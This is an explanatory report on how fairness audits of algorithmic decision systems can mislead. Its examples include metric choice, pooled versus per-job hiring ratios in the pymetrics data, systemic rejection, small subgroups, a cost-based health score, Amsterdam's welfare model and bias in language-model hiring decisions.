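Equalising the error rates would require a different threshold for each group. For violent crime in the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, instead of 25% for both. (Their text swaps the 31% and 17%, but that contradicts their explanation that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) With these thresholds, some white defendants would go to jail while Black defendants with a higher risk went free. Making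 the scores for Black defendants barely better than random could also equalise false-positive rates, but it would help nobody.

Their argument assumes that the scores measure real risk and that mistakes harm everyone about equally. They acknowledge that biased arrest data would undermine the first assumption. They also warn against relying on calibration alone. For example, a bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank could use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

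Unequal error rates are therefore a reason to investigate the threshold, the data and the inputs, but they do not prove discrimination by themselves. American employment law treats a low impact ratio similarly.

### Who should choose the metric?

Choosing a single metric for a rule is a value judgment. By choosing selection rates, New York City prioritized equal access to jobs over equal accuracy. That choice is defensible, partly because error rates are hard to obtain in hiring. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, though hard to justify for predicting crime. But a New York audit can't show whether a tool rejects a larger share of qualified applicants in one group than in another.

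A rule that doesn't specify a fairness metric lets the company under audit choose one. If groups A and B in the example of 1,000 people each were job applicants, the vendor could truthfully report that the predictive value and the true-positive rate are both 70% for both groups. A rejected applicant from group B could reply that the tool recommends 50% of group A and only 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.40. The EU AI Act requires providers to define metrics before testing, but this only partly limits their choice, because a provider could run informal tests first and then define a metric that its system passes.

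The metric also affects whether an audit reaches a conclusion. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested auditors who collect a model's outputs step by step until they have enough evidence. On one standard data set, these auditors often couldn't reach a verdict about error rates, partly because an error rate uses only some of the people in the sample. A vendor that wanted to avoid a clear failure could prefer an error-rate metric.

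Regulators could reduce these problems by requiring audits to publish the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each group. Anyone could then calculate any metric based on yes-or-no predictions, as readers of ProPublica's tables can. Publishing each group's rates also guards against misleading improvements. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) notes that a gap can narrow because the better-treated group's results get worse. However, few hiring audits could supply these numbers, and someone would still have to decide which gaps are acceptable.

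### The same predictions can get very different scores

Even after the metric is fixed, the auditor still has many choices to make. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. They measured racial fairness as the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, where 0 means no gap and 1 is the worst possible result.

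They then evaluated each version in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions. The 28 ways combine three choices:

- Grouping: compare white people with everyone else, or compare every racial group separately and report the largest gap.
- Exclusions: keep all racial groups in the test data, or leave out those that the developer had dropped from the training data.
- Subset: use all the test data or one of six parts of it, such as only Los Angeles, only San Francisco or only US citizens.

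The best and worst results were at least 0.9 apart for 94.51% of the models, and the results covered the whole range from 0 to 1 for 5.80%. One model with typical variation scored 0.638 on the full data with every group separate, but other choices lowered its result to 0, a perfect score.

Some of this spread probably comes from very small groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and in a group that small, one person's result can move an error rate from 0 to 100%. The study also covers only one prediction task, and the researchers strongly discourage some of the exclusions they tested. The figures show how much a determined company could change the results, and results in a typical audit may vary much less.

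Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing the evaluation that makes a model look best or reporting only the most favorable metric. New York's rules permit milder versions of these choices, such as leaving out very small categories or limiting the data to one region.

The proposed remedy is to run every reasonable evaluation and publish all the results. This takes little extra work for a finished model, because the auditor can reuse the same predictions each time. Readers could then see whether a reported 0.05 is typical of the model or the best of 28 results.

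## How can a system pass overall and still fail particular groups or people?

An impact ratio summarises a set of decisions, and somebody has to choose the set. If a tool favours Black applicants for one job and white applicants for another, an auditor who adds the two jobs together may find no disparity at all. Suppose the tool screens people for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
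|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Black applicants fall below the four-fifths line for the finance job, and white applicants fall below it for the warehouse job, with a ratio of 0.75. Both gaps are too large to put down to chance (z is about 2.8 and 3.1), yet the pooled figures show perfect parity. The higher selection rate for Black applicants in the warehouse does not help a Black applicant whom the tool rejects for the finance job.

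Pooling can also hide a disparity when every job disadvantages the same group. This happens if that group mostly applies for jobs where the tool recommends a lot of people:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with a high selection rate | 90 of 150 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job with a low selection rate | 15 of 50 (30%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 0.75 |
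| Both jobs together | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It also works in reverse. If Black applicants mostly apply for jobs where the tool recommends few people, a pooled audit can show a disparity even though the tool treats both groups alike within each job. A pooled ratio therefore depends on which jobs people apply for as well as on how the tool treats them.

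### What pooling hid at pymetrics

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from Bommasani and colleagues. They studied 4.2 million applications, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, that were all screened by pymetrics. The company trained its models separately for each client, using the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and those of random players from its database for contrast. Different models could therefore favour different groups.

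The table compares pooled results, like those pymetrics had published, with results for each position tested separately. It counts only positions that still showed adverse impact after correction for multiple tests.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
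| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every group passes in the pooled columns. The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions where the researchers could test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The other 974 positions had too little data on race to test, so their results are unknown. The researchers applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the findings, or roughly 4 of the 82. Without it, the count rises to 136, and they think this uncorrected count may matter just as much to a regulator deciding whom to investigate.

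The positions that failed were a tenth of the total but received a quarter of the applications because they were unusually popular. They received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, while the average for all tested positions was at most 200. Popular positions were more likely to fail partly because a test detects a disparity more easily when more people apply, so some positions with fewer applicants probably had disparities that the test missed.

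The 25.9% is a share of Black applicants' applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes it as a share of the applicants. Of Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one failing position, and many of them got a recommendation anyway. A better measure of the harm is the shortfall, the number of extra recommendations a group would have received if the failing positions had selected its members at the same rate as the most selected group. The shortfall is 11,513 for Black applicants, or about 7% of all their applications, and 29,320 for Asian applicants.

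Bommasani and colleagues call the pooled analysis an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidance, which was written to find out whether a single employer discriminates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Pooling has some value, because many positions attract too few applicants for a separate test, and a vendor's pooled rates show whether its products recommend fewer Black applicants on balance. But a buyer can mistake a good pooled ratio for evidence about one particular job, and New York's rule makes this easy to do by allowing pooled data.

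### Why the study reports both 0.90 and 0.84

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, but the paper's tables list an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 beside the same selection rate of 52.5%. The researchers call this figure a "microaverage across positions". It appears to average the ratios from individual positions, with more weight on those that received more applications.

In the warehouse and finance example, the pooled ratio is 1.00, but the average of the two jobs' ratios is (1.00 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. No ratio can exceed 1, so favourable treatment in the warehouse can't make up for unfavourable treatment in finance.

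An average of this kind is biased downward. Even if a tool treats four groups identically, one will have the highest selection rate by chance, and the other three will get ratios below 1. The effect is strongest for positions with few applicants. It may partly explain why white applicants have an average ratio of only 0.96 despite having the highest pooled rate.

Splitting applicants into more groups lowers the average ratios further, because each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, and with more groups that rate is more likely to be high by chance. pymetrics recommended 53.0% of Black women, slightly more than the 52.5% for all Black applicants, but the average ratio for Black women is lower, at 0.80. Average ratios are therefore not comparable between audits that divide people into different groups.

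Averages by occupation can also hide failing positions. In computing jobs the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction. In management the average was 0.87, and 5 of 34 positions failed. Only architecture and engineering had an average below 0.8, and the researchers could test just 8 positions there for Black applicants and 10 for Asian applicants.

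### How pymetrics passed an earlier audit

In summer 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University audited pymetrics with the company's cooperation. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes the terms. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings. The auditors could publish unflattering results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper but were not involved in the audit's methods or results.

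The auditors read the code and records for seven models that pymetrics had built for clients, and got the underlying data for one of them. They confirmed that:

- the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, by sex and by race
- the models did not take race or sex as an input
- a client couldn't get a biased model through the checks by supplying manipulated data about its own employees
- a second data scientist reviewed each model against a checklist of more than 100 questions.

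The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. This is compatible with the later results because the auditors checked something much narrower. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group. The audit established that released models had to reach a ratio of 0.8 on those people. It did not cover the company's yearly checks on real applicants.

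A model can pass on the reference group of past players and still fail on the people who apply for a particular job. Applicants for an investment banking job, for example, may differ from past players in general, and the differences may vary by racial group. Wilson and colleagues raised this possibility but considered the yearly checks a reasonable safeguard, because pymetrics said it replaced any model that failed them. The later data show that many positions had adverse impact at some point in the four years, but not whether pymetrics caught and replaced the models responsible.

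Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told HR Dive, a trade news site, that the results were a surprise because pymetrics had seemed likely to be an example of best practice. She added that buyers tend to take an audit "at face value". The auditors had explained at length what they hadn't examined, but a client who heard only that pymetrics had passed would not have known about these gaps.

### Rejected by every employer

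A vendor that screens applicants for many employers can also shut out individuals, whatever group they belong to. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where someone applies to several positions and is recommended for none of them. They count "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants rarely go back to people who weren't recommended.

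Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if employers decide independently. The researchers therefore compare the actual rate with an independence baseline. If s is the selection rate at each of k positions, then:

```
chance of rejection everywhere, if decisions are independent
  = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × ... × (1 − s_k)
```

pymetrics' models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, independent decisions would leave about 3% of people who applied to four positions with nothing (0.418⁴). The actual figure was 10%. Among those who applied to ten positions it was 4%, when the same rough calculation gives less than 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline uses the selection rates of the positions that each person actually applied to, and systemic rejection was above it for every number of applications.

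The way pymetrics worked explains much of this. It stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications to every client during that time. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, and anyone who applied to two employers using the same model got the same score twice. That was rare, however. Most of the overlap came from separate models that scored the same game results similarly.

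No impact ratio can detect systemic rejection. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people all apply to the same two employers, and each employer recommends 50 from each group:

| Whom the employers recommend | People rejected by both | Impact ratio at each employer |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the same people | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| They choose independently | about 50 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Each chooses the people the other rejects | 0 of 200 | 1.00 |

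The ratio uses only group totals at each employer, which are identical in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, an auditor has to track each person across employers. The vendor can do this, but an employer can't with its own records, and the workforce reports that large American companies file with the government contain only anonymous totals. Even if someone counted the people whom every model rejects, discrimination law might not help them, because they may have no protected characteristic in common.

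It's less clear how much of the overlap is unfair. Independent decisions may not be the right ideal, because a strong candidate should do well with most employers and a weak one badly. As a check, the researchers examined the 83,000 made-up applications that economists had sent to large companies, and found rejections consistent with independent decisions. For example, 3.2% of the made-up applicants who applied to ten positions heard back from none, against a baseline of 6.4%. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having one vendor assess everyone.

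That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their CVs to be equally appealing, which removes the main reason for employers to agree about an applicant. Real applicants differ in ability, so a hundred recruiters working separately would probably also reject some of the same people. The stored scores and shared models are better evidence that the vendor adds to the overlap in rejections.

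The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people. Each of them would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the system as a whole excluded none of them, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models that plausibly suited them, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Few people in the data applied to nearly that many positions. About 84% applied to only one, and 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% figure represents around 20 people.

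### What the pymetrics data leave open

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the total harm, since they couldn't count affected people whose race was missing or test positions where too few applicants gave their race. They are probably right about the total, but for any single position, including the people whose race is missing could raise or lower the ratio.

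Much of the hiring also took place outside the United States. London was the most common city, and only 16% of applicants gave the US as their country, though more than half gave no country. The four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark for jobs outside the US, but a ratio below 0.8 in London has no legal significance under American law.

The data end in December 2022, four months after pymetrics was sold, so an employer can't use them to judge how the current product behaves. They may not be much use for judging CV screening either, because pymetrics scored applicants on games.

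The study didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so nobody can say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have been good employees. Bana suggested to HR Dive that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. An employer that did this regularly would learn about the people its tool normally rejects.

The data also don't show that human recruiters would have been fairer. The study of 83,000 applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.6% at pymetrics, because a name test holds qualifications constant and a comparison of selection rates doesn't.

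### Fair by race, fair by sex, unfair to Black women

Dividing the results by job still leaves the question of which groups to compare. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example. A system approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 100 people in each category, the results are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
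| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system that rejects every Black woman and every white man can still show parity in an audit by race and in an audit by sex. The disparity appears only when auditors compare combinations of race and sex.

The pymetrics data show a milder version of this problem. The pooled selection rates for women and men were 55.1% and 55.7%, and less than 1% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women, so an audit by sex alone would have found little disparity. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. For Black men, tested as a separate group, the share was 35.4%. Both shares are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants together, though some of the increase comes from comparing each group with the highest selection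 rate among eight groups. Black women's pooled selection rate was slightly higher than Black men's, so these figures mostly reflect race and don't show an additional disadvantage for being both Black and female.

The earlier company-funded audit left out such intersectional groups because the federal categories treat race and sex separately. pymetrics had been interested in including them, but according to Wilson and colleagues, the worry was that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations don't require could lead to a legal dispute. New York's law, by contrast, requires ratios for race and sex combined.

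### Why nobody can check every subgroup

Checking race and sex together can reveal disparities that neither shows alone, and the same could be true of age, disability, religion and other characteristics. But the number of groups grows quickly with each characteristic added. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, an auditor can define a group by requiring, excluding or ignoring each one, which gives 3¹⁰ combinations, or about 59,000. Even if every group were large enough to test and the system were perfectly fair, testing each group at the usual 5% significance level would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

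Nor can a system be fair to every group that someone might define afterwards. As Kearns and colleagues point out, the people whom a system got wrong are themselves a group, and it treated all of them badly. They therefore ask the auditor to fix a family of groups in advance, and propose this condition for each one:

```
group's share of all people
  × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|  ≤  γ
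```

A group's violation is its share of applicants multiplied by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. Suppose the overall selection rate is 50%. A group that makes up 30% of applicants and has a selection rate of 48% has a violation of 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.006. A group that makes up 2% of applicants and has a selection rate of 20% has a violation of 0.02 × 0.30, which is also 0.006. If γ is 0.01, both groups pass, although the system selects members of the smaller group at less than half the overall rate.

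This weighting keeps the amount of data manageable, because an auditor needn't measure tiny groups precisely. The sample has to grow only in proportion to the number of characteristics, even though each added characteristic triples the number of groups. But the weighting also means that the definition protects the smallest minorities least.

Finding the worst-treated group is also a hard computing problem, which Kearns and colleagues prove is equivalent to a standard task in machine learning. Suppose a system approves half of all applicants, and an auditor trains a second model to predict its decisions from protected characteristics alone. If the second model is clearly more accurate than random guessing, then either the people it predicts will be approved or those it predicts will be rejected form a group with an unusual selection rate. In the example above, the second model could predict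 every decision correctly from one rule about race and sex.

The equivalence implies that no method can always find the worst-treated group in a reasonable time when there are many characteristics, even if the groups are as simple as "Black, female and over 40". This holds under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. In practice, ordinary learning methods often succeed, and the researchers used them to audit and train models on a crime data set with 18 protected characteristics. But a badly treated group may still exist even if such a search finds none.

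More computing power doesn't help an auditor test groups that have too few members. If a system rejects half of all applicants, the chance that it would reject four particular people by luck is 0.5⁴, or 6%, so an auditor who sees all four members of a group rejected can't rule out luck at the usual 5% level. If the system rejects 80% of applicants, a group needs at least 14 members before the rejection of every member would rule out luck at that level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this kind of limit for groups of different sizes.

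An audit needs far more people to detect an ordinary disparity than to detect total exclusion. If two groups have selection rates of 50% and 40%, exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 30 in each, the observed gap would have to reach about 25 percentage points to be significant.

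Comparing error rates between groups can require even larger samples. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, used simulations to measure how often a standard test detected a true gap of five percentage points. The test detected it 9% of the time with 500 patients per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. None of the 78 patient groups in the study's own data reached 8,000. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

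Researchers have tried to draw more reliable conclusions from small samples. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes an approach that stabilizes estimates for small groups by starting from a prior assumption about likely rates. It also describes a newer measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, that needs much less data than earlier ways of comparing groups across many characteristics. These methods reduce the problem, but they can't recover information that a very small sample doesn't contain.

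*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows how much an audit's ability to detect a gap depends on group size. The researchers planted the same 15-percentage-point gap in groups of different sizes. Their test certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. They recommend publishing the raw gaps with group sizes, confidence intervals and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. They also recommend treating a group with no certified gap as unresolved rather than cleared.

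For groups that stay too small, they suggest looking at how the system reaches its decisions: which inputs it uses, how those relate to the protected characteristic, and what the organisation's records show about its practices. If a hiring tool rejects all three Black women over 60 who apply, three cases are too few to prove much, but the auditor can still find out whether the tool lowered their scores because of the year they graduated.

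## What can a test miss about decisions in real use?

An auditor can compare the right groups, with plenty of people in each, and still learn little about how a system treats people in practice. The auditor may check the system's predictions against the wrong outcome, or test it on people unlike those it will be used on. A language model may answer a short test prompt differently from the longer one an employer uses. And a person often makes the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation.

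### A health score that predicted costs instead of illness

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the tool's inputs and predictions, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

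The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
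| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for costs. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so a score that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. The researchers suggest reasons for the lower spending that include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

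Selection rates would have been misleading too. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, which gives White patients an impact ratio of about 0.63. A New York-style audit, which compares selection rates without accounting for who needed help, would have reported a disparity against White patients.

To find out how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

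| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The study's best-known figure is larger and comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm would have in advance, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what retraining could achieve.

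The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%.

The study can't show how common the problem is in other tools, though the industry widely uses costs as the target. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because some illnesses go undiagnosed and the sickest patients may not be the ones a programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed undiagnosed illness by using laboratory results, which also showed Black patients in worse health at the same score.

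Hiring tools can have the same flaw. Many learn from past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which can be biased. If supervisors underrate women and an auditor treats their ratings as the truth, the audit can show equal true-positive rates while the tool overlooks many capable women.

### Amsterdam's welfare model in the test and in the pilot

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, using 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender or ethnic background. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit them at home, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection. The city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*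 (2025) describes the results.

The city chose to equalise the false-positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The original model's results depended heavily on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
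| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures favour Dutch applicants, while the last favours non-Dutch applicants.

Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city's caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

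The city then retrained the model after reweighting the past cases. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among cases that hadn't, it did the reverse. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe their algorithms, the city listed equal treatment among the advantages of the coming pilot and cited its bias analysis.

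From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on every incoming application. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

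One likely source of trouble was the training data. More than half of those cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. A mismatch like this can upset the city's chosen metric even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model gives two groups equal false-positive shares in a test, and then goes into use where only 10% of each group deserve investigation:

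```
false-positive share = false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

in the test:   group A   0.300 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.15
               group B   0.375 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.15

in real use:   group A   0.300 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.27
               group B   0.375 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.34
```

Wrongful flags become much more common, and their rates are no longer equal between the two groups. Lighthouse Reports thinks the mismatch explains the extra investigations, which the city could have prevented by raising the score needed for a flag. It found the reversal by nationality harder to explain. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may have contributed to some of the gaps.

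The evidence has other weaknesses. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, and it could not reproduce some of its earlier results exactly. The model completely replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so nobody knows whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off between fairness metrics when it says a gain on one is mathematically guaranteed to bring a loss on another, because a more accurate model can improve on several at once.

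### When does a result carry over to other people?

Some measures carry over to a new population better than others. A tool's true-positive rate for women stays the same if the qualified women who apply resemble the qualified women in the test, even if the share of women who are qualified changes. The selection rate for women stays the same only if that share is also unchanged and the unqualified women also resemble those in the test.

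A gap between men and women can appear in use, even if the test found none, when the mix of applicants differs from the mix in the test. Suppose a tool selects 80% of qualified women under 40, 50% of qualified women over 40, and 65% of qualified men of any age. If the test includes equal numbers of qualified women from each age group, the true-positive rate for women is 65%, the same as for men. If 80% of the qualified women who apply are over 40, the women's rate is 56%, while the men's is still 65%.

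An auditor who knows the real mix of applicants can correct for this by giving older women more weight in the calculation. Ceross and Zhu cite Wadekar and Reiter, who use each person's chance of entering the test sample to estimate a system's error rates in the whole population, and who show that unweighted figures can misrepresent those rates. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who study which population changes leave an outside auditor's conclusions intact. In their own comparison, Ceross and Zhu kept a set of census records and predictions fixed and changed only the population weights, and the measured disparity changed with them.

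Weighting only helps with differences that the auditor has recorded. If the test data don't include age, the auditor can't correct for having too few older women. If the test included no older women, weighting can't help either, because there are no results for them to weight.

### Language models can fail when the prompt gets longer

In a typical counterfactual test, the auditor gives a language model a CV and a short instruction to assess the candidate. An employer's prompt might also describe the company, its culture and how selective it wants to be. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether these details matter. They put names associated with Black and white men and women on 111 real CVs from the IT sector and asked several models whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt included one of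 four instructions not to discriminate.

In one study, four open models given a plain prompt had racial gaps of less than about two percentage points in interview rates. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small, one of the open models, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women over men, generally by smaller margins.

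When the researchers removed the language from Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same size, so that language does not seem to explain the result. Asking commercial models to reason step by step before answering made the racial gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Such interactions are hard to predict, so a test of one prompt is weak evidence about another.

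The prompts were still simpler than real hiring. They mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study compared only two races and two sexes, so an employer can't use the results to predict how large the gap will be in its own system. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models in the study.

Later studies found similar preferences in other settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on candidates for Japanese companies in finance and health care. All five favoured women, even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on made-up candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's demographic characteristics stated outright. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise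 identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. New York's audit categories omit disability, so a complete audit under that law could miss these models' bias against disabled candidates.

Wang and colleagues trace most of these effects to alignment, the later stage of training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. In ten pairs of models with the same architecture, the advantage for women was about five times as large after alignment. But the models without alignment were hardly fairer, because they barely responded to qualifications either.

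Other studies disagree about which groups benefit. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which An and colleagues tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, on about 361,000 made-up CVs. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) instead found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. The two studies used different CVs and tasks, which may be enough to explain the difference.

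The wording of the job advertisement can also affect a model's scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. The models gave female candidates lower scores when an advertisement used "agentic" language, which typically stresses traits like ambition and independence. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty. Advertisements with coded hints that some people weren't welcome lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more. These effects came mainly from a label stating the candidate's race or sex. Most real CVs lack such a label, so the effects could be smaller in practice.

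Adding detail to a prompt doesn't always increase bias. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) gave six models 1,388 vehicle claims and varied the claimant's stated gender, whether the prompt included a name, and whether it included an account of what happened. With both the name and the account, no model treated men and women significantly differently. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did when at least one was missing. Most of the bias involved people described as non-binary or with no stated gender, whom an audit of only men and women would leave out.

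An auditor should therefore use the same prompt, documents and settings as the deployer, rather than assume that either a short or a long prompt is the harder test. If each customer configures the tool, each configuration may need a separate test. Companies have also released newer models since the studies were done, and the studies can't settle how those models behave.

### Avoiding last place without winning more often

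A test can use a realistic task and still measure the wrong part of the result. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and Wang (2026) asked GPT to evaluate startup pitches that were identical except for the founder's name, which suggested a gender and a race. Across 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented groups. It avoided ranking them last, but this didn't make them more likely to win.

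To see why the choice of outcome matters, suppose a model ranks five equally good pitches 100 times, and each set includes one minority founder. These invented numbers follow the pattern in the study:

| Place | Times the minority founder would get it by chance | Times the model gives it to the minority founder |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 20 |
| Third | 20 | 20 |
| Fourth | 20 | 35 |
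| Last | 20 | 5 |

If an investor drops only the lowest-ranked pitch, minority founders advance 95% of the time and other founders about 76% of the time. An audit of this stage would show a large advantage for minority founders, but that advantage doesn't help them get funded if the investor funds only the top-ranked pitch.

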